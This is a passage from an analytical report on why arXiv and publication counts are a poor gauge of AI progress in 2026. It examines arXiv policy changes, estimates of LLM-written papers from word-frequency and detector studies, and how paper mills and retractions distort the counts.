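
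Gault (2026) applied the sixfold figure to the whole of computer science, which can't be right. Computer science had 19,618 papers in September 2026, so a sixfold rise would have started from about 3,300. But the field already had more than 5,500, including cross-lists, in January 2022.

Comparing single months can also mislead, because submissions usually peak in spring and autumn, according to an arXiv post relayed by Price (2018) in *Preprints*. The arXiv page *Authors and titles for July 2026* lists 4,580 entries in cs.AI, and Contaldi gives 6,008 for September. That 31 percent increase may be partly seasonal, and the two sources also date papers differently.

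### Changes in arXiv's rules

Four rule changes in a year affected who could post to arXiv and what they could post. Each is more likely to lower the count than raise it, so none explains the record months.

| Date | Change | Likely effect on the count |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Computer science reviews and position papers need acceptance by a peer-reviewed journal or conference first | A lasting drop in computer science |
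| January 2026 | New authors need an endorsement from an established one | Fewer or later papers from newcomers |
| May 2026 | Authors who submit unchecked AI output risk a one-year ban | Fewer papers from banned or cautious authors |
| October 2026 | Each submitter may send two papers per calendar month | Fewer papers, later papers, or the same papers from other submitters |

A review article summarises other people's research, and a position paper argues for an opinion. The Decoder reported that neither was ever an official content type, though moderators had allowed both at their discretion. 404 Media likewise described the 2025 change as stricter enforcement of old rules. Anyone who looks for structural breaks using only a list of formal policy changes would therefore miss changes in how strictly moderators apply existing rules.

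Suppose computer science has 1,000 papers a month, and 50 are reviews or position papers. If the stricter rule admits only 10 of those, the count falls to 960 even though researchers write as much as before. Year-on-year growth is then about 4 percentage points too low for twelve months. After that, both months being compared fall under the new rule, so the growth rate recovers, but the count stays lower.

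The 2025 rule may have contributed to the shortfall in cs.CL, since the period Contaldi examined begins just after it. But it can't be the main cause, because growth in that category had already slowed to 21 percent in the first nine months of 2025, well below its fitted trend of 44 percent.

Before January 2026, a new author could qualify to post on arXiv with an academic email address. Under the endorsement rule, a newcomer who knows nobody on arXiv may post later, post elsewhere or add an established researcher as coauthor. Posting later or elsewhere can lower the paper count without any loss of research, while adding a coauthor lengthens the author list and leaves the paper count unchanged. The rule took effect within the same three months as the upward break that Contaldi found. Comparing totals before and after the rule would therefore make it look as if requiring endorsements brought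 in more papers, which is implausible.

CERN Courier (2026) describes the bans as a one-strike rule. They depend on evidence such as invented references, but could also remove a banned author's honest papers.

### The monthly cap

The cap took effect on October 1, 2026, the day arXiv announced it, so September's count is unlikely to include papers submitted early to avoid it. A limit of three active submissions at a time had existed since 2024, according to 闻乐. Rejected papers use up the monthly allowance, so an author with two papers rejected early in the month adds nothing to that month's count and can't submit again until the next.

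A researcher with four finished papers might now post two in October and two in November, or combine them into two longer papers. Posting later moves part of the count to another month, while combining papers permanently lowers it, even though the research is the same. All four papers might still appear in October if a coauthor submits two of them, because the cap applies only to the person who submits. The blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around the cap this way.

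Submissions probably rose in October despite the cap because it affects few people. For example, if 940 people send one paper, 50 send two and 10 send five, the total is 1,090. A strict cap of two papers each would cut the total to 1,060. If the number of submitters then grew by 5 percent, the total would be 1,113, higher than before the cap.

Data from mathematics suggest that very productive authors are rare. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) found that 3.8 percent of active authors had five or more papers between January and August 2026, and only 0.49 percent had ten or more. The cap would have allowed each author to submit sixteen in that time. These figures count every paper an author contributed to, so the share who submitted that many themselves must be smaller. However, the figures may underestimate the cap's effect on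 AI, where conference deadlines lead authors to post several papers at once.

The cap may have lowered October's total, even though that total, 42,152, was a record. At the average pace of the previous two years, September's total would have grown to about 41,500 in October even without a seasonal rise, and growth had been speeding up. September and October 2026 each had 22 weekdays, so a longer working month doesn't explain the increase.

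Boboris defends the cap as a temporary measure while arXiv improves its tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. Before AI, the effort of writing limited how fast most people could submit, and moderators dealt with the few exceptions. The September submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said in a statement that a fairly small proportion of authors were sending many low-quality papers and taking up a disproportionate share of moderators' time.

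Avasthi replies that the cap mostly misses those authors, because a paper mill can rotate its submitters, while a laboratory that finishes three papers after two years of work has to hold one back. Avasthi would prefer software that checks whether data and code support a paper's claims, and also objects that the cap covers every field although cs.AI grew fastest. Submissions in mathematics more than doubled in a year, according to Contaldi's figures, which weakens the objection to covering every field.

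They also cast doubt on the idea that a few prolific people caused the surge. About two-thirds of the growth in mathematics papers came from an increase in the number of distinct authors. Dietterich could still be right about the moderators' workload, because rejected papers take up their time and never appear in Contaldi's data. If so, removing the prolific people would reduce the workload much more than the number of published papers.

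Avasthi also argues that moderators' capacity, rather than the amount of science being done, now determines how much enters the record each month. The October total doesn't support this yet. It could become true if more researchers finish three or more papers a month and can't find a coauthor to submit the extra ones. The arXiv count would then grow more slowly than the research behind it, and the gap would be widest in the fields where AI had raised output most.

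## Estimating how much of the growth comes from AI-written papers

arXiv submissions in September 2026 stood about 63 percent above their old trend, and LLMs are the obvious suspect. To work out how much of that excess they account for, a forecaster needs two numbers: the share of papers or authors that use an LLM, and how many more papers a user writes as a result. Researchers have measured the first number far more often than the second.

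A high share of LLM-assisted papers doesn't by itself mean that LLMs have increased the number of papers. Suppose authors used an LLM for 60 of every 100 papers. If they would have written all 60 anyway, LLMs have added nothing to the count. If using an LLM lets them write 36 percent more papers, then 36 of every 136 LLM-assisted papers are extra, or about 16 of the 60.

### Shares estimated from word frequencies

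ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022. Within months, words such as "pivotal", "intricate", "showcasing" and "realm" became much more common in computer science abstracts. Nobody can tell from a single "pivotal" whether a person wrote the sentence, but across thousands of papers the shift gives a rough estimate of how much text LLMs have modified. The method treats a collection of texts as a mixture:

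D(x) = (1 − α) × P(x) + α × Q(x)

Here P(x) is the probability of seeing the text x if a person wrote it, Q(x) is the probability if an LLM modified it, and D(x) is the probability of seeing x in the mixed collection. The share of text in that collection that LLMs modified is α. For example, if a single word appears in 10 percent of human sentences, 30 percent of LLM-modified sentences and 14 percent of this year's sentences, then α is (14 − 10) / (30 − 10), or 20 percent.

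In 2025, Liang, Zhang and colleagues applied this method to 1,121,912 papers from arXiv, the biology preprint server bioRxiv and the Nature group of journals (*Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*). They estimated P from papers that predate ChatGPT. To estimate Q, they had an LLM reduce human-written paragraphs to outlines and then write new paragraphs from the outlines, because an LLM given only a title tends to invent results, which would make the sample unrealistic. Their estimate of α is the value that makes the observed sentences most probable.

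By September 2024, their estimate was 22.5 percent for computer science abstracts and 7.7 percent for mathematics abstracts. The same model gave 2.4 percent for computer science in November 2022, before ChatGPT was released, so a couple of points are probably error. When the researchers mixed human and LLM text in known proportions, the estimates were off by less than 3.5 points. Having an LLM proofread the abstracts raised the estimate by only about one point, which suggests the method mostly detects heavier rewriting.

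The 22.5 percent is a share of sentences, though people often quote it as a share of papers. If every abstract had ten sentences and every author let an LLM rewrite two of them, α would be 20 percent even though every paper had LLM help.

The estimate also depends on how researchers produce the LLM sample. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) points out that two teams estimated 18 and 35 percent for the same set of computer science abstracts from early 2024, because they used different prompts and models. The paper's own method needs no LLM sample. It starts with 379 words whose use jumped after ChatGPT's release, and fits a straight line to each word's frequency from 2018 to 2022 to predict how common the word would be without LLMs.

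One of those words, "these", appeared in 50 percent of biomedical abstracts in December 2025, against a predicted 33 percent. Even if every LLM-assisted abstract contained "these", at least (50 − 33) / (100 − 33), or 25 percent, of abstracts must have had LLM help. Holzwarth and colleagues then search for abstracts containing any of a large set of words. Almost every LLM-assisted abstract contains at least one word from a large enough set, which brings the minimum close to the true share.

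By this method, 89 percent of the biomedical papers from December 2025 had some LLM-assisted writing. The figure for abstracts alone was 68 percent, since authors have more places to use an LLM in a whole paper. In samples of equal length, the share was 68 percent for discussion sections and 32 percent for methods sections. Over all of 2025, the share by country ranged from 28 percent for first authors in Britain to 85 percent for those in South Korea.

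The straight line is the weakest part of the method, because by the end of 2025 it ran three years past the data behind it. People who read a lot of LLM text may have picked up its vocabulary, which would make the estimate too high, while authors who delete words like "delve" make it too low. Cunningham and colleagues, who track 300 words that LLMs favour, warn that such lists may stop working as the models improve. However, in a publisher's survey from mid-2025, over 70 percent of respondents said they used LLMs for help with writing, so the high figures are plausible.

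Few papers disclose AI use, so authors' statements can't replace these estimates. Liang and colleagues read 200 computer science papers from February 2024 and found two that disclosed LLM use. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026), a study of the medical preprint server medRxiv, found declarations of AI use in 3.6 percent of preprints from 2025.

### Scoring papers one at a time

A detector scores each text on how much it resembles LLM writing and flags those above a threshold. Most detectors are classifiers trained on human and LLM text. Unlike the mixture method, detectors let a researcher compare groups of papers or pick out individual ones.

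False positives matter most when few papers are AI-written. Take 1,000 papers, of which an LLM wrote 50, and a detector that catches 80 percent of those but also flags 2 percent of the human ones. It flags 40 AI-written papers and 19 human ones, so about a third of its accusations are wrong. For an estimate of the total, a standard correction known as the Rogan-Gladen adjustment removes the error:

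true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

In this example the true share is (5.9 − 2) / (80 − 2), or 5 percent. The correction works only if the researcher knows both error rates, which may differ for new models or another field. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) therefore recommends treating a detector score as a noisy measurement and carrying its error through to the final estimate.

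Correcting for a detector's errors can more than double the estimated share of AI-written papers. In *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026), a detector flagged 11.2 percent of medical articles from March 2025. Before generative AI became popular, it flagged between 0 and 2.2 percent of each month's articles. It caught only 40 percent of the papers whose authors disclosed LLM use. Correcting for those error rates raises the March 2025 share to between 24 and 28 percent. This estimate is rough because some authors who disclosed LLM use may have used it for only a few sentences.

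Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, applied both kinds of method to arXiv papers. The commercial detector Pangram flagged 23.3 percent of ordinary computer science abstracts from 2025, up from 2.7 percent in 2023, and none of the 2020 to 2022 abstracts they tested. But when they ran it on the full text of 430 papers whose abstracts it had flagged, it flagged only 58 percent. Many authors apparently write the paper themselves and have an LLM write the abstract, so the share of flagged abstracts overstates the share of papers that are wholly AI-generated.

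Editing makes detection harder because detectors respond to style. An author who rewrites an LLM's sentences removes the word choices that detectors pick up. The opposite error occurs when an LLM polishes a human draft and adds those word choices. A detector could flag a paper on a two-year experiment because the team had an LLM write it up, yet miss a carefully edited LLM-written paper with no real research behind it.

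Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026), in *SnapJudge*, found this problem even with detectors that rarely flag purely human text. They took passages from papers published from 2019 to 2021, had 15 LLMs write replacements, and trained detectors on the pairs. Of the peer reviews that people had written and an LLM had polished, the detectors flagged between 17 and 42 percent as AI-generated. Detection is also difficult in mathematics for other reasons. Pangram's latest version, at its own threshold, caught only about a third of the proofs that leading LLMs had written.

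Huang and colleagues then applied one of their detectors to arXiv papers that contain proofs, taking one paragraph and one proof from each. By August 2026, the detector flagged 23.1 percent of the paragraphs and 17.6 percent of the proofs in mathematics, up from almost none before 2023. It had wrongly flagged fewer than one in 10,000 passages from before ChatGPT.

They also trained detectors to separate AI-polished text from AI-generated text. The detectors worked well on test data, but in recent arXiv papers they classed up to 31.1 percent of a month's passages as generated and at most 1.1 percent as polished. The researchers had expected more polishing, and suspect that authors now commonly use LLMs for more than that. People may have done the work that an LLM-written passage describes, so the 31.1 percent isn't a share of AI-generated research.

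| Estimate | Texts | Date | What the percentage counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22.5% (Liang and colleagues) | Computer science abstracts | September 2024 | Sentences that an LLM modified |
| 23.3% (Elazar and Antoniak) | Computer science abstracts, reviews excluded | 2025 | Abstracts flagged |
| 89% (Holzwarth and colleagues) | Biomedical papers | December 2025 | Papers with any LLM-assisted writing |
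| 23.1% (Huang and colleagues) | Mathematics paragraphs | August 2026 | Paragraphs flagged |

Three of the four estimates are close to 23 percent, but that is a coincidence, since they count different things in different years.

The mathematics figure helps test whether AI-generated papers explain the surge. Mathematics submissions to arXiv more than doubled in the year to September 2026, when they reached 8,203. If 23.1 percent of those papers were entirely AI-generated and would not otherwise exist, removing them would leave about 6,300, still 60 percent more than the year before. For AI-generated papers to explain the whole increase, the detector would have to miss more than half of them, but in tests it caught about nine in ten unedited paragraphs by leading LLMs. Much of the increase must therefore come from papers that people wrote or edited heavily, though AI may have helped them find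 the results.

### Output after authors start using LLMs

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) is the largest attempt to measure how much more LLM users publish. It covers 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024, drawn from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, a server for working papers in the social sciences and law. The main arXiv result excludes the core AI categories so that a boom in AI research wouldn't be mistaken for an effect of LLMs.

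The researchers identified LLM users by applying the word-frequency method to one abstract at a time. They counted an abstract as LLM-assisted if its estimated α was above 10 percent. An author's adoption date was the month of their first LLM-assisted paper, and the researchers assumed that the author used LLMs from then on. All coauthors of the paper counted as adopters. The comparison group was authors with no LLM-assisted paper by June 2024, and the researchers gave each one a random adoption date so that there was a "before" and an "after" to compare. Everyone in the study had posted at least four papers between 2018 and 2021.

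The researchers then compared the change in adopters' monthly output with the other authors' change over the same period. If adopters went from 10 papers a month to 13 while similar authors stayed at 10, the estimated increase would be 30 percent. They left out the month of adoption because an adopter by definition posts a paper that month.

Kusumegi and colleagues found that adopting LLMs was associated with posting 36.2 percent more papers on arXiv, 52.9 percent more on bioRxiv and 59.8 percent more on SSRN. They also used names and institutions to guess who was a native English speaker. The increases ranged from 23.7 percent for arXiv authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries to 89.3 percent for bioRxiv authors with Asian names at Asian institutions. This pattern is consistent with LLMs saving the most time for people who write in a second language.

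The study also tested whether good writing still indicates good research. The researchers measured the complexity of the writing by sentence and word length, and treated later publication in a journal or conference as a sign of quality. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers without detectable LLM help, but a lower chance among LLM-assisted papers. The same reversal appeared in review scores for about 7,200 submissions to the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that polished LLM prose often hides weak work. Reviewers may also mark a paper down because it sounds like an LLM, which would explain some of the reversal. In either case, a forecaster can't use writing quality to remove weak papers from a count.

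### Problems with the comparison

Kusumegi and colleagues state that their study does not establish that LLMs caused the increase. Researchers choose when to start using an LLM, and someone with three projects nearly finished has more reason to try one but would have posted more papers that year even without it.

The way the study identifies adopters makes this worse. An author whose output happens to rise in 2023 has more abstracts for the detector to flag, and so is more likely to count as an adopter. An author who posted in 2022 and then left research would fall into the comparison group and lower its average output. Both effects would make adopters look more productive even if LLMs saved no time.

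The way the results change with the detection threshold fits this objection. When the researchers raised the threshold from 10 to 50 percent, the increase on arXiv fell from 36.2 to 20.1 percent. They think this happened because a high threshold puts light users of LLMs in the comparison group, which hides part of the real effect. But a high threshold also wrongly flags fewer authors, so some of the original 36.2 percent may have come from authors who wrote many papers without ever using an LLM. The data can't show which explanation accounts for more of the drop.

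The increase does not depend heavily on counting every coauthor as an adopter. It was still 25.1 percent in fields where papers most often have a single author. The results also held when the researchers divided the credit for each paper among its authors, so longer author lists are not the main cause.

Other features of the study could make its estimates too low for 2026. Authors who heavily edited LLM text ended up in the comparison group. The data stop in June 2024, before LLMs could reason at length or carry out long research tasks. The study also leaves out anyone who had posted fewer than four papers by the end of 2021. An increase of 20 to 50 percent is a reasonable estimate for established arXiv authors in 2023 and 2024, but nobody has a comparable figure for the models of 2026.

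### Survey papers and papers with no human writer

An LLM can draft a survey paper, a kind of review article, without running any experiments. *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers* (Lin, Shan and colleagues, 2025) found 10,063 computer science papers on arXiv from 2020 to 2024 with words such as "survey" or "review" in the title. The number grew every year, and faster from about 2022. The papers' average score on an AI detector also rose, as did the number of authors who posted more than three surveys in one month with hardly any collaborators. More than five reviews of the same new software standard, the Model Context Protocol, appeared within about a month.

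Lin and colleagues' evidence shows a change in behaviour more clearly than it shows AI authorship. Surveys were already multiplying before ChatGPT, and AI research was growing quickly. They also found that ten recent surveys on one topic shared 60 to 70 percent of their references. LLMs could have picked those references, but the topic could equally have a standard reading list, and the researchers had no comparable set of older surveys to check against.

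Elazar and Antoniak confirm that surveys and other reviews are more likely to look AI-written. Pangram flagged 43.3 percent of computer science reviews from 2025, compared with 23.3 percent of other papers. Word-frequency results for reviews need particular care, because that method classed 13.1 percent of reviews from before ChatGPT as LLM-written. But there are too few reviews to explain much of the growth in the total. Elazar and Antoniak estimate that computer science had about 12,000 reviews and 141,000 other papers in 2025. At Pangram's rates, flagged papers that aren't reviews outnumber flagged reviews by about six to one.

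arXiv's stricter rule for reviews and position papers could halve the paper count in a small category such as Computers and Society while barely affecting the count in computer vision. Such papers made up about 49 percent of Computers and Society, compared with 2.4 percent of computer vision.

Some systems go further and produce an entire research paper. AI Scientist-v2, for example, chooses an idea, runs the experiments and writes the manuscript. Ma (2026) writes in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* that the system's developers reported that one manuscript scored above the average human acceptance threshold at an ICLR workshop. Workshops are smaller meetings attached to a conference, and they usually accept weaker or less finished work than the conference does. One good manuscript also doesn't show how often the system fails.

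Reviewers' approval has become weaker evidence too. Ma cites a report in *Nature* that AI had generated 21 percent of the reviews at a major AI conference. If an LLM writes the paper and another LLM recommends it, the acceptance may reflect only a stylistic bias the two models share.

### Could LLM users explain the September excess?

The increases that Kusumegi and colleagues measured allow a rough check on the arXiv surge. If a share *a* of authors adopts LLMs and each adopter writes a fraction *u* more papers, total output rises by *a* × *u*. An excess of 63 percent therefore requires *a* = 0.63 / *u*.

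| Increase per adopter | Authors it describes | Share of authors who must adopt | Excess if everyone adopts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23.7% | arXiv, Caucasian names, English-speaking countries | 266% (impossible) | 24% |
| 36.2% | arXiv average without AI papers | 174% (impossible) | 36% |
| 47.6% | arXiv average with AI papers | 132% (impossible) | 48% |
| 89.3% | bioRxiv, Asian names, Asian institutions | 71% | 89% |

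If LLMs raise an author's output by 89.3 percent, the top of the measured range, 71 percent of authors would have to use them to explain the whole excess. Those authors would write about 82 percent of all papers, which isn't absurd given the 89 percent that Holzwarth and colleagues found in biomedicine. But the 89.3 percent increase describes one group of biologists, and every arXiv average in the study is much lower. With any of the arXiv figures in the table, LLM use by established authors can't explain the whole excess, even if all of them use LLMs.

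The calculation leaves out newcomers, who accounted for much of the recent growth in mathematics. Suppose the number of authors is also 20 percent above its trend. Papers per author then have to rise by only 36 percent, because 1.20 × 1.36 is about 1.63. At an increase of 47.6 percent per adopter, that requires about 75 percent of authors to adopt LLMs. Some newcomers may be on arXiv only because an LLM made it possible for them to write a paper, and a study of established authors can't detect that effect.

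The example also assumes that the LLMs of 2026 save no more time than those of 2023, and that adopters were as productive as everyone else before they started using LLMs. One way of reaching 63 percent is to extend arXiv's growth from 2016 to 2024, but many authors already used LLMs by 2024, so that trend includes part of the LLMs' effect. Papers made for sale and real growth in research could each account for some of the remainder. The example is useful mainly for ruling out the simplest explanation, in which the same researchers do the same work and LLMs only speed up their writing by the amount measured in 2024.

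### Is the flood itself a sign of progress?

A defender of paper counts could accept these estimates and still argue that AI-written papers don't necessarily distort the count. No LLM in 2020 could write a passable research paper. Today LLMs can, and they also produce real results. Huang and colleagues mention the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing algebra problem, as one that LLMs have tackled. If AI does work that once required a mathematician, more papers may mean more research. A count that rises for this reason would be a more direct sign of AI progress than it was when people did all the work.

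This argument is right about the direction. A surge of competent AI-written papers is evidence that LLMs have become able to write them. A forecaster who removed every such paper from the count would lose some genuine research and hide the improvement in LLMs that caused the surge.

The surge in papers is still a poor measure of how much AI has improved, because it also depends on how many people use the models. Suppose LLM users write 40 percent more papers than they otherwise would, and the share of authors using the same LLM rises from 10 percent in the first year to 50 percent in the second. A field that would have published 100 papers a year without LLMs would publish 104 and then 120, an increase of about 15 percent with no improvement in AI.

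AI can also improve without the paper count rising. Once nearly everyone uses an LLM, a much better model may lead to stronger papers rather than more of them, and a proof of a famous conjecture counts as one paper, just like the sixth review of the Model Context Protocol. arXiv's monthly cap now also limits the count, for reasons unrelated to what AI can do.

Ma's argument about effort explains why paper counts are especially uninformative now. LLMs have removed much of the effort that once kept people with nothing to report from publishing. But someone still has to follow the reasoning, examine the data and look for errors, and automated checkers miss many serious mistakes. Papers can therefore pile up faster than anyone can find out which are right. Better models won't necessarily fix this, because people who are paid per paper can keep using worse ones.

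Suppose one system produces 1,000 papers, of which 50 contain a correct new result, and its successor produces 500, of which 200 do. The paper count falls by half while the number of correct new results quadruples. To see the improvement, a forecaster would need to know which results are correct and how difficult they were, but publication records don't include that information.

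## Estimating how many papers come from paper mills

Papers made for sale may account for part of the growth that honest LLM use can't explain. Forecasters need a separate estimate of how many there are, though any estimate of AI-written text will include some of the same papers.

### From template to published paper

A mill usually starts from a template. Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, describe premade sentences in which only the specialist terms change. The mill then adds invented data or old figures. In AI, the equivalent would be to describe the same algorithm in many papers, with a different application each time.

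The mill also sells places in the author list. *Publication and collaboration anomalies in academic papers originating from a paper mill* (2021) examined a Russia-based company whose online offers typically listed the paper's topic, the number of places for sale, the price, the deadline and the journal's quartile (the quarter of its field's ranking it falls in). Buyers learned the journal's name only after paying. The company claimed to have sold 5,961 places by March 2022.

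*BuyTheBy* (Richardson, Hong and Abalkina, 2026) collects 18,710 advertisements from seven paper mills. The median price of a first-author place was $788, and later places cost less. Richardson (2026) estimates that all five places on a five-author paper would cost around $3,000. About 12,000 of the advertisements mention Scopus, because many buyers work for institutions that give credit only for papers in certain databases.

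A journal still has to accept the paper. A mill can submit it to several journals at once, bribe an editor, or target a special issue. Special issues are themed collections run by guest editors instead of the journal's regular staff, and a careless or cooperative guest editor can let through dozens of papers. The papers then enter the databases, along with any invented authors and purchased citations.

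Some author slots go on sale after peer review. Retraction Watch's *Buying a first author slot can cost you anywhere from $56 to $5,600* describes a March 2024 advertisement for slots on a solar energy paper that had supposedly passed the revision stage. A Springer Nature journal published a paper with the advertised title that September.

An arXiv preprint is of little use to someone who needs a paper indexed in Scopus, so paper mills probably inflate counts of journal and conference papers much more than arXiv counts. They are unlikely to be the main cause of arXiv's surge in 2026.

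### The growth of suspected mill papers

*The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing* (Richardson, Hong and colleagues, 2025) combined several expert lists into a set of 32,786 suspected mill papers. The experts had mostly looked for text and images shared by supposedly unrelated papers.

The researchers also looked for editors who had accepted such papers. The journal PLOS ONE names the editor who handled each paper, so they could test whether an editor had accepted more papers that were later retracted than chance would predict. They ran a similar test on papers that readers had criticised on the website PubPeer. The 45 editors they flagged had handled 1.3 percent of the journal's papers but 30.2 percent of its retracted ones. Part of that gap results from the method, because having many retractions was one way to be flagged. But 25 of the 45 had also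 written papers that PLOS ONE retracted, which is harder to explain by chance.

Brokers connect mills with journals. One company, ARDA, lists journals in which it guarantees publication. Archived copies of its website show 14 journals in January 2018 and 86 in March 2024. Scopus later dropped a third of its journals that were on ARDA's 2020 list, compared with 0.5 percent of all its active journals. ARDA then replaced many of the dropped journals with others, a practice that Richardson and colleagues call "journal hopping". A forecaster who excludes a fixed list of bad journals will therefore miss papers that mills later place in other journals.

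Journal hopping also distorts counts for individual journals. *The Landscape of problematic papers in the field of non-coding RNA* (2025) describes journals whose annual output grew substantially while mills used them and fell sharply after the mills left. Subject labels can be unreliable too. One journal on ARDA's list covered special education but published a paper about malware detection.

Richardson and colleagues estimated how long several kinds of paper took to double in number across all of science. The last column shows each doubling time as an annual growth rate.

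| Papers | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected mill papers | 1.5 years | 59% |
| Retracted papers | 3.3 years | 23% |
| Papers with PubPeer comments | 3.6 years | 21% |
| All papers | 15 years | 4.7% |

The 1.5-year doubling time is for suspected papers, and their number depends partly on how hard people look for them. If mills published 10,000 papers every year, and experts caught 5 percent of one year's papers but 20 percent of a later year's, the suspected count would quadruple with no growth in fraud. Richardson and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also extrapolated their trends from 2020 onwards, so the doubling time is weak evidence about mills in 2026.

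A study of cancer research suggests slower growth. Scancar and colleagues trained a language model to recognise papers whose titles and abstracts resemble those of retracted mill papers. The share of cancer papers it flagged rose from around 1 percent in the early 2000s to just over 15 percent in the early 2020s, doubling roughly every five years. Some of the early flags were probably mistakes, so the true share of mill papers may have grown faster. The number of flagged papers peaked in 2022 and then fell slightly, perhaps because publishers acted against mills or mills changed their templates.

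### AI in the mass retractions

The publisher Hindawi retracted an average of 26 papers a year from 2009 to 2019. By August 2023 it had retracted 3,936 that year, according to Science Integrity Digest's *Hindawi’s mass retraction of “Special Issues” papers* (2023). Almost all came from special issues. *Computational Intelligence and Neuroscience* had 585 retractions, more than any other journal on the blog's list of the most affected. It and four other computing journals on the list accounted for 39 percent of the total.

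*How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (Oppenlaender, 2026) reports that Hindawi had retracted 11,486 papers by February 2026, or 3.2 percent of everything it had published since 1997. Not all of these papers have been proven to come from paper mills. Hindawi's standard retraction notice lists six possible signs of manipulation and states that the publisher found at least one but did not investigate whether the authors knew.

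Paper mills appear to have moved towards computing. Cheng, Yang and Allen (abstract in Price, 2026, *Tracking the Retracted Paper Mill Articles*) studied 10,409 mill papers that publishers had retracted by 2024. In 2011–2016 the most common linked keywords were mainly biomedical, such as "cells" and "cancer". In 2021–2024 they included "model", "data" and "algorithm". The shift may partly reflect which publishers investigated their journals, since Hindawi's computing journals were among those with the most retractions.

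*Artificial intelligence in the retraction spotlight* (2026) reviewed 335 retracted journal articles about AI. Of those with a known issue type, 82 percent had appeared in special issues. Journals typically took 46 days to accept the special-issue papers and 80 days to accept the regular-issue ones. Manipulated peer review was the most common reason for retraction. Only two of the notices mentioned authors admitting they had used AI to prepare the paper, so few of these retractions can be attributed to LLM writing.

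The 335 papers are a convenience sample, so their number is not an estimate of how many AI papers are fake. The reviewers searched Scopus for "AI" or "artificial intelligence" together with variants of "retract", which would miss a paper that used only "neural network". They also left out conference papers, although much of the most important AI research appears at conferences.

### AI research and applied machine learning

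A count of AI research should include papers whose main claim is about an AI method, such as a faster way to train a neural network. Papers that use an existing network to grade essays or predict crop yields are mainly about education or farming, so they don't belong in that count. These applied papers can show how widely people use AI, but they are weaker evidence of how fast the technology itself is improving.

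Many of the known fakes seem to be applied papers. The journals in the 335-paper review covered engineering, education, therapeutics and diagnostics, and a large group were interdisciplinary. But the reviewers classified journals rather than the claims in each paper, and an engineering journal can publish AI research.

In *Mapping Academic Integrity*, Zhou, Lou and colleagues (2026) found that the small topic of AI-enhanced learning had a retraction rate almost 300 times the average for all science, which works out at about 35 percent of its papers. The rate for electrical engineering and computer science as a whole was only 0.34 percent, but this was still the highest of any broad discipline.

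A forecaster can estimate how many suspected paper-mill papers are about AI methods, rather than applications of existing ones, by reading a random sample. Say 30 of 200 make a claim about AI methods and the other 170 apply existing ones. If the full database contains 10,000 suspected papers, the forecaster should subtract about 1,500 from the AI research count. The forecaster must also remove genuine applied papers from that count, or it will mix two definitions of AI research.

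### Why retractions are late and incomplete

The simplest correction is to subtract retracted papers, but most suspected mill papers haven't been retracted. Richardson and colleagues matched suspected papers to OpenAlex and found that publishers had retracted only 28.7 percent of the matched papers. They expect this share to eventually be around 25 percent, because retractions aren't keeping up with new mill papers.

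Retraction also takes time, with a median delay of 550 days in the 335-paper review. Oppenlaender found medians of 480 days at Hindawi, 643 at Springer Nature and 1,568 at PLoS, the publisher of PLOS ONE. Subtracting retracted papers can therefore create false growth in publication counts. Publishers have retracted about 12,000 papers from 2022, according to Zhou and colleagues, but they have had less time to examine papers from 2024. Subtracting retractions would therefore remove many fakes from 2022 but leave most of those from 2024.

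Publishers also differ in how willing they are to retract. Elsevier has retracted about 4 of every 10,000 papers, compared with Hindawi's 320. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which publishes many computer science conferences, has only 354 retractions, and 347 of them came in one quarter of 2021. ACM describes its threshold for retraction as "extremely high", so its low total is weak evidence that its conferences are free of paper-mill papers.

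Publishers often retract papers in batches, so a count of retractions can depend on the dates chosen. *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (Mohasel Arjomandi, 2026) followed biomedical papers published from 2015 to 2023. Publishers retracted 418 of them for mill-related reasons between February 2024 and October 2026. Starting the count four months earlier raised that number to 3,141, because it then included the mass retractions of late 2023.

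### Correcting a screening result

Automated screening can cover recent papers that nobody has investigated yet. Its accuracy depends on two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of mill papers that the screen flags, and specificity is the share of genuine papers that it correctly leaves alone. The Rogan-Gladen adjustment for AI-text detectors works here too, written in these terms:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

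For example, if a screen flags 6 percent of papers and has a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.97, the true share of paper-mill papers is (0.06 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.97 − 1), or about 4.5 percent.

The estimate is very sensitive to specificity because genuine papers far outnumber fake ones. With the other inputs unchanged, a specificity of 0.99 gives a true share of 7.2 percent, while 0.95 gives 1.5 percent. A specificity below 0.94 would give a negative share, a sign that at least one input is wrong.

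Scancar and colleagues' model flagged 9.87 percent of 2.6 million cancer papers. Its sensitivity was 0.87 in both of their tests, but its specificity was 0.96 in one and 0.99 in the other. Corrected for the model's errors, the share is about 7 percent if the specificity is 0.96 and about 10 percent if it is 0.99.

Both figures may be too high. The supposedly genuine papers in the tests came mostly from elite journals or from Nordic and Taiwanese institutions. A genuine but formulaic paper from an ordinary hospital may look more like a mill paper than those do. If the true specificity were 0.92, the corrected share would be only 2.4 percent. The model flagged only about 1 percent of papers from the early 2000s, which suggests that it rarely flags genuine papers. But it was trained on mill papers from the 2010s and 2020s, and older papers may differ from those simply because they cover older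 topics.

None of these rates can be applied to AI research. A screen for AI papers would need its own test set, with genuine papers from the same years, countries and kinds of venue as the papers it will check. If the screen's known fakes came mostly from Hindawi, it might learn to recognise applied papers from special issues and miss fake papers about AI methods.

### How mills change a growth rate

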